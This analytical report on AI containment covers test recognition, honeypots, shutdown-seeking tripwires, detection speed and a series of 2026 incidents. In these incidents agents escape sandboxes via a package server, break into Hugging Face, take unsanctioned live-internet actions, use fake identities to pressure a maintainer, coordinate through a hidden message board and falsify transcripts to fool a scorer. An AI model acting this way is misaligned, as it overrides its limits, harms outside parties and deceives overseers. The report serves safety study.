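An AI that recognises 90% of the traps could take up to 10% of real opportunities and still have the same record in the trials as an AI that recognises none and takes 1%. If it recognises 99% of the traps, the trials put practically no limit on the share of real opportunities it could take.

### Whether AI systems can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

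In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests, covering nine leading models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, the kind of system most likely to encounter a honeypot in a sandbox. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examined a model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. A simple classifier could tell from this activity whether the model was handling a test, and the results suggested that models may readily identify current deception tests as artificial.

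Later results also suggest that models can distinguish tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in all six openly available models it examined, with scores above 0.7. Li and colleagues asked 12 models whether transcripts from a collection of 746 came from tests. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial model families. These scores partly reflect style, because the model that wrote a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed.

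In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues found much clearer recognition when they asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. For each group of traditional tests, the model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The result isn't directly comparable with Li and colleagues' scores because the two studies used different transcripts and measures.

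Neither experiment shows that a model would notice a test without being asked, or behave differently if it did. Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit on what a model would recognise spontaneously. That limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning the model produced as it worked. In alignment tests, the model stated that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, depending on the test, and reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76%. In real conversations, the rates were 0.018% and 0.12% respectively.

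The table applies these shares to 300 clean honeypot trials, on the assumption that the model leaves alone every trap it recognises.

| Measure of recognition | Share of tests | Limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% |
| States that it is being tested (highest figure) | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Reasons about oversight (highest figure) | 76% | 4% |
| Recognises the test when asked (lowest figure) | 98.9% | 90% |

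The same 300 trials could therefore be anything from a fairly good record to no evidence. A model's stated reasoning probably understates how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it, while its answers to direct questions probably overstate this. Some evidence also suggests that recognition affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

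### Making the trap realistic

Many existing tests don't meet the condition that an AI can't recognise a trap, but better tests can come closer. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, removed the last reply, and had the model write a new one. On all three measures, the model's recognition rates for these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates for real conversations, so it would have labelled at most about 14% of the simulations as tests. If honeypots were equally hard to recognise, 300 clean trials would limit the true rate to about 1.2%.

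Agents are harder to fool because simulated tools have to respond as real ones would. In a further experiment, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools used by OpenAI's internal coding agents. A separate copy of the same model then compared a real session with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, once the imitator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

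A honeypot still has to add an opportunity that wasn't in the original session, and the most serious opportunities are the least believable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the environment was. For example, an agent that fixes websites would have good reason to doubt an unguarded copy of its own weights. Passwords left in files are much more believable because they are common on real computers. Honeypots are therefore likely to measure small violations better than major escapes.

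Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its result. For a honeypot, that would mean measuring how often the same model recognises the same bait as a test. Without that figure, the 1% limit is not a measured bound on what the AI would do outside the test.

### A tripwire the AI wants to trigger

An AI with bad intentions has a reason to leave a honeypot alone if it recognises it. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed reversing this incentive in a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* describes an AI whose primary goal would be to get itself shut down, while helping people would come second. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) had already suggested that an AI with this goal could serve as a tripwire for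 dangerous capabilities.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes and communicates with people through a restricted interface. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying capability can get out of it. A simple, fast and reliable off switch sits just outside the inner sandbox, and the outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. An AI too weak to reach the switch does useful work instead, while a dangerous one gets out of the inner sandbox and switches itself off.

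The developers have to build an exit for each capability that worries them. For unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public website and tell the AI about it. The first visit to the site, by anyone, would open the inner sandbox or shut the AI down. A visit might also reveal a network connection the operators had left open by mistake. For skill at manipulating people, they could set puzzles about human thinking that are easier than real manipulation, and open the sandbox if the AI solves them.

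Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who follow this plan will never create a dangerous AI. It has four assumptions:

- For every dangerous combination of capabilities, a strictly lower combination is enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Before developers try a dangerous AI, they try one that lies between those two combinations and finish evaluating it.
- That AI immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
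- The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AIs.

Before the developers could create a dangerous AI, they would have tried a weaker one that shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. The proof is valid, but Conitzer calls its assumptions "rather strong" and presents it mainly to show how hard it is to make the plan foolproof.

The assumption about exits requires developers to anticipate every dangerous capability, which is much like listing every covert channel. If an AI can manipulate people through the interface but can't solve the puzzles, the inner sandbox is too strong for it to escape, and developers get no warning.

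The assumption about an intermediate AI rules out large jumps in capability. Suppose capability were a single number, with the inner sandbox failing at 40 and danger starting at 60. If each new AI scored 15 points more than the last, at least one would land between 40 and 60. With steps of 25 points, developers could go straight from an AI that scores 38 to one that scores 63.

The AI must also have exactly the goal its developers intended. If its goal is to press the switch, it might find a way to do so without shutting down, and then gather resources to keep the switch pressed. If its goal is simply to be shut down, it might choose a destructive method. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the AI's goal is to shut down by pressing the switch. But training instills goals imperfectly, and an AI with a general habit of completing every objective might postpone the shutdown to finish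 its other work.

Unlike a honeypot, this design isn't weakened if the AI knows about the test. If the AI wants to shut down, its continued operation is evidence that it can't reach the switch. But this means very little if the AI has acquired some other goal, and the operators can't tell the two cases apart by watching the switch.

The assumption that developers will stop seems the least realistic. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and each time it does, the next warning comes at a higher level of capability. Even a tripwire that works carries a risk, because people might come to depend on an AI that runs for years before it works out how to shut itself down. Conitzer therefore prefers exits that an AI either finds at once or never finds.

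He presents the design as a possible addition to other safety measures. That role is sensible because even an incomplete set of exits could give a useful warning if the AI acquired one of the listed capabilities first.

### Detection after a breach

Some alarms, such as intrusion detection systems that look for code running outside its permitted area, go off only when the AI is already somewhere it shouldn't be. Babcock and colleagues point out that with such detection, a failed attempt has consequences for the AI, and the AI can't accumulate progress. Suppose an AI has to defeat two layers and has a 10% chance of defeating each one on any day it tries. If it can keep its gains, it needs about 20 days on average. If the operators detect every partial breach and restore the box each night, it has to defeat both layers on the same day, which takes about 100 days on average.

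Detection is much harder once an AI has left the box, because the operators no longer control its surroundings. Turchin imagines treating the whole world as a larger box, in which computer networks are monitored for unusual activity and segments of the internet can be switched off. He recognises that finding a rogue AI in an unknown place would require monitoring everywhere. Even a correct alarm may come too late to reverse the escape. If an AI copied itself once an hour, and every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 copies after ten hours, and switching off the original would leave 1,023 running.

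### Response time

Turchin treats detecting abnormal behaviour and safely shutting the AI down as separate problems. An alarm prevents harm only if

t_detect + t_respond < t_harm,

where the terms are the time needed to notice the problem, the time needed to stop the AI, and the time the AI needs to do damage. A second saved in response is worth exactly as much as a second saved in detection, and response often has more seconds to save.

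In the earlier example, an air gap leaks 1,000 bits a second. If a detector notices the leak after one second and an engineer takes ten minutes to cut the power, about 75 kilobytes get out. A detector ten times as fast would make almost no difference. An automatic switch that acts within a second of the alarm would reduce the leak to 250 bytes, which is still enough for several encryption keys.

Automatic shutdown is practical only if false alarms are rare. With the detector that goes off in 1% of harmless runs, it would interrupt 9,999 harmless runs in every million runs, and developers would be tempted to return the decision to a person. A lower false-alarm rate therefore allows a faster response as well as reducing work. False alarms are also less disruptive if operators can easily reverse the pause, and Turchin proposes that every trigger stop the AI until its owners decide to restart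 it.

The means of stopping the AI also have to work when operators need them. Turchin's suggestions include a safe mode inside the AI's program, separate hardware that can turn it off, and a power supply that cuts out unless people confirm every hour that it should continue. The hourly confirmation would stop the AI if operators couldn't be reached, but it wouldn't help if they confirmed without noticing a problem. Cloud computing complicates shutdown because the people running an AI may not know where its computers are and may need another company to switch them off.

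An AI's records can still be dangerous to read after the AI has been stopped. Turchin warns that an AI might plan for its own shutdown and leave something in the logs for investigators to find. Babcock and colleagues say that alarms may need to censor the details of what happened. Operators would then know quickly that something was wrong but take longer to find out what, so they have good reason to stop the AI before investigating.

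Response time is at least easy to measure. Babcock and colleagues include outside supervision, tested by varied drills, among their medium-cost measures. Operators could stage an escape without warning and time the response, but they would need many drills. If ten in a row ended within five minutes, the chance that the next response would take longer could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting that upper limit below 5% would take 59 such drills in a row.

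## How barriers have failed in tests and in real use

Real incidents, as well as drills, now provide evidence of how fast operators notice and stop an AI that has got past a barrier. During 2026, several developers and a government testing body reported that their agents had acted on outside systems without permission. Most of these incidents happened during tests of how well a model could attack computers, so the barriers were under unusually heavy pressure.

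### Measured rates

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) presents AISI's escape benchmark. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Leading models reliably escaped from sandboxes with common weaknesses, especially configuration mistakes and exposed controls. The large models had high success rates on tasks that would take a security professional less than half an hour.

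Five attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model escapes. By the benchmark's own method, a model that escapes in all five has a true success rate between 57% and 100%, and one that never escapes could still have a rate as high as 43%. Pooling tasks of similar difficulty narrows these ranges.

A sandbox's failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the token budget. Models released after the paper's first version had 100 million tokens, 40 times the earlier limit of 2.5 million. If every 2.5 million tokens gave an independent 5% chance of escape, a model would escape 5% of the time under the earlier limit and 87% of the time under the later one.

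The benchmark measures whether models can escape, while AISI's tests of July 2026 unintentionally measured how often agents overstep their task unprompted. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had left the internet open and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to find the limit of the models' abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Two of the actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

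| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% may not apply to a new set of runs. The nine runs aren't independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going out of bounds, though agents also went out of bounds in other runs where they had everything they needed.

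AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, a set of virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. No agent tried to, but this is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because agents with an open internet connection had little reason to leave. All 19 actions still count as escapes in the broader sense, because AISI had approved the connection for downloading tools, not for contacting strangers.

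### Software breakout

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. They could install programs from a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. The server fetched new programs from outside the network. Network controls were meant to block other outgoing traffic.

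According to OpenAI, agents began exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package server on 8 July and reached the internet through it. The next day, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. When network controls blocked one of them from connecting to the internet, it went around them through the package server. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its dataset-server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

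Agents defeated or bypassed every barrier, though all were in place. An agent that used the package server had to defeat only one layer, although the box seemed to have several.

OpenAI had already repaired the server once, after agents gained administrator control of it on 26 June. It took the server offline on 5 July, removed a password that many agents shared, blocked the flawed functions and brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were on the internet again. Repairing known flaws keeps an attacker out only if few unknown flaws remain, and the agents found several in this product.

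Breakouts continued on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take control of the host machine. The weak point was again the kernel that the container shared with the host.

The test also gave agents a reason to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another. OpenAI had trained the internal research model behind most of the activity to be highly persistent, which helps with long tasks but also made the agents less likely to give up on impossible ones.

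A day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after an escape, KQED reports. That model's only route out of its sandbox to the internet was also an internal service for fetching software packages.

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic test in April, researchers told Claude Mythos Preview to try to get out of a restricted environment. The model succeeded, emailed the researcher in charge and published details of what it had done. The result is good evidence of its ability to escape but little evidence of whether it would have tried without the instruction.

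### Leakage between agents

Agents in the ExploitGym test were also not supposed to communicate with one another. Test isolation is one of the six properties that Babcock and colleagues require of a container, but the package server undermined it. In May, two months before the breach, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the server asking whether any other agent could upload it. Others found the note and left their own. All of them had permission to use the server, so they did not yet have to exploit a flaw.

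In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel, like the tax service's temporary file. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, agents found another place on it to leave messages. Removing their write access might not have stopped them from communicating, since a server that records one agent's requests can pass that record to the next.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) measured how much the agents used this channel. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. During the main phase of the attack, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

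Many tests assume that agents work in isolation, so their results may not hold when agents can share what they find. If 1,000 isolated agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, operators can expect about one escape, but if the agents can communicate, one discovery may be enough for all of them to escape. Wijk and colleagues saw a group of agents reach milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

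The channel also carried information from one test to the next. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. In AISI's tests, one agent used the open internet in the same way, leaving public offers of help for others working on the same challenge. Resetting each agent does not prevent this if the place where it leaves its notes is not also reset.

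### Persuasion of people

In the most serious of the AISI cases, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. A volunteer maintainer had to approve the change, and the agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to people to try to get them to run its code.

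The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm but considered the margin narrow in several cases, because avoiding harm depended on human vigilance. These people are better seen as an unplanned outer barrier, which AISI neither trained nor supervised, than as gatekeepers who could release the AI.

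In a later review of the case, Anthropic disclosed on 23 October that it was "very difficult to shift" Mythos 5 from the attack once it had begun, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people had little effect. Operators therefore can't rely on telling a model to stop instead of cutting its connection.

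None of these incidents involved an AI persuading its operators to loosen its confinement. In the Hugging Face case, persuasion was unnecessary. After a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package server to send messages and reach other systems, then advised that the test could continue.

Agents persuaded other agents. Wijk and colleagues describe "recruiters" that looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part in experiments that could ruin their own runs. An AI guard similar to these agents might also respond to appeals from its peers.

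### Tampering with logs and tests

The agents in ExploitGym wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. At least a fifth of them expressed a clear interest in altering the transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined (about 7%) contained a false entry, which showed either a different command from the one the agent had run or a false result.

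All the false entries found were small trials and easy to spot. Well-made ones would be harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. The agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and nobody found a case of an agent erasing something already in the main record.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is difficult to reconcile with the 96 transcripts unless the two accounts refer to different records. Wijk and colleagues give a specific example of a command that returned a word it could not have produced, so their finding seems safer to rely on. The barrier was a log outside the agent's reach, which protected past entries but did not ensure that new ones were accurate.

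The agents rarely tried to disguise their reasoning and often plainly described their plans to deceive the scorer. This openness made the investigation possible, and it is a reason to monitor what models write as they reason, at least while they continue to reason so openly.

Another weakness in the evidence was that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of the records because there were so many. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them.

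### Boundaries set up wrongly

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them a model had entered a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. The test environments were supposed to confine the models by having no internet connection, but they had one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environments.

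The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The earlier evidence on evaluation awareness concerned models that recognise tests, whereas these models mistook real use for a test. Their behaviour is therefore also a poor guide to what they would do if they knew the systems were real.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took passwords and similar credentials, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It worked out that the company was real but carried on.
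- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's own security removed it. The model had considered that this might be the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

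The newest model behaved best, but three unplanned incidents in different environments are too few to establish a trend. None of the models had to break out of anything, and the first and third attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords.

The same kind of mistake occurred at other companies. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta confirmed a case in August in which a model gained internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular, exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Google also traced its incident to a misconfigured test environment. Developers that use the same testing firm can fail for the same reason, even if each has its own safeguards.

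In OpenAI's DNS incident of 20 September, a barrier existed but had a gap. The case therefore falls between Anthropic's, where the barrier was missing, and those in July, where barriers were defeated. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, though it found no evidence of a compromise. OpenAI announced a pause the following day, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

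Sometimes an instruction is the only barrier. Anthropic disclosed in October that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and performing example tasks on random pages. The police system marked the tip as spam. In another Anthropic case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. In both cases, the web access worked as intended.

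### Detection and response

The time before anyone noticed ranged from days to months.

| Case | Barrier meant to hold | State of the barrier | Time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | No barrier between the agents and the internet | Absent by choice | Up to 3 days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Sandboxes and network controls | Present but defeated | 11 days from renewed internet access |
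| Anthropic, three organisations | No internet connection | Absent by mistake | About 3 months for the earliest |

AISI responded fastest. It noticed data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Anthropic found its incidents within a day of starting to look, but it only started because of OpenAI's case. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the incidents.

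The OpenAI figure needs a qualification, because some of the company's staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, and alarms on 27 June and 5 July led to investigations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on. Detection therefore worked to some extent, but the people who understood that the agents were cooperating weren't the ones who decided how to respond.

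Even after the final alarm, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. Automatic shutdown would have protected most of the secrets, since the agents read those more than two hours after the alarm.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from the affected environment, required virtual machines for high-risk code, and put separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster. It is also adding decoy-based tripwires. Monitors now check agents' reasoning in training and testing, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work.

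A response within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the 13-hour advance through Hugging Face, but too slow for Mythos 5's package, which was online for only about an hour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this estimate isn't an independent test, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying the same incident. The DNS incident happened less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plan, while parts of the work were still under way.

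AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, is adding finer network controls, and is building monitors that can block an action during a run. It will also check that tasks are solvable. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside firms. A summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

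### Limits of the record

Most of these models were running without their usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack test infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Even a reduction that large leaves a risk over many runs. If the chance of an attack fell from 10% to 0.1% per run, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one attack in 1,000 independent runs.

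Incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate because developers seldom publish the number of runs in which nothing happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. These cases show that the problem extends beyond one company, but without the total number of runs, they don't show how common it is. Anthropic's figure of six in 141,006 is a rare exception, though it combines many kinds of test.

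Other cases probably remain undiscovered. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation disclosed attempts to compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI first said it had notified dozens of outside parties about its agents' behaviour, and later put the number at more than 100. In late September, the research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, but could not confidently attribute them to any company.

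Early accounts also change. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been looking for test answers on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Their investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but it lasted six days on OpenAI's premises and did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

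None of these systems is a superintelligence, and several were detected through their own clumsiness. OpenAI opened its investigation of 5 July after heavy agent activity crashed the package server, and Mythos Preview announced its own escape by email. A more capable AI that wanted to stay hidden would probably avoid such mistakes, so detection is likely to take longer with future systems.

### Which scales would have predicted the failures

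A scale based on capability gives the clearest warning about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI was testing how well a persistent model could attack computers, so the model clearly counted as one that "may reach" level 3 on Williams and Yampolskiy's scale. That level requires an air gap, which would have ruled out a package server connected to the outside. The same scale would have ruled out AISI's open internet access. AISI says that the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

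Using the communication scale, the operators would have noticed the package server only if they had counted everything an agent could write to. If they had counted only the agents' answers, they would have missed it, because the server was there to bring software in. Counting all the layers would have misled them, because the sandbox, the virtual machine and the network controls looked like a deep defence. They would have got the right warning by counting only the layers on the shortest route out.

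The weak points existed because removing them would have made the agents less useful. Agents need software packages to do realistic work, and OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to make such compromises, but no one could have predicted from a cost grade which convenience would allow an escape.

None of the scales would have predicted the incidents at Anthropic, Meta or Google, because a grade describes the box that operators intended to build. Suppose that operators set up the boundary wrongly with probability m, that this always allows an escape, and that a correctly built box fails with probability b. The total risk is

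P = m + (1 − m)b.

If the chance of a setup mistake (m) is 2% and the chance of the box itself failing (b) is 1%, the chance of an escape (P) is about 3%. Making the box a hundred times less likely to fail lowers P to 2.01%, while halving the rate of setup mistakes lowers it to 1.99%. A setup mistake doesn't always lead to an escape, so m should count only the mistakes that an agent would find and use.

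Anthropic lists measures that could have prevented its incidents, including checking every internet path before a test. A script that tries to reach an outside address from each machine would do much of this checking, and it would be a light measure. It would probably have found Anthropic's open connection before the first run, but it would not have found OpenAI's route through the package server, which was open only to an agent that could exploit the flaw.
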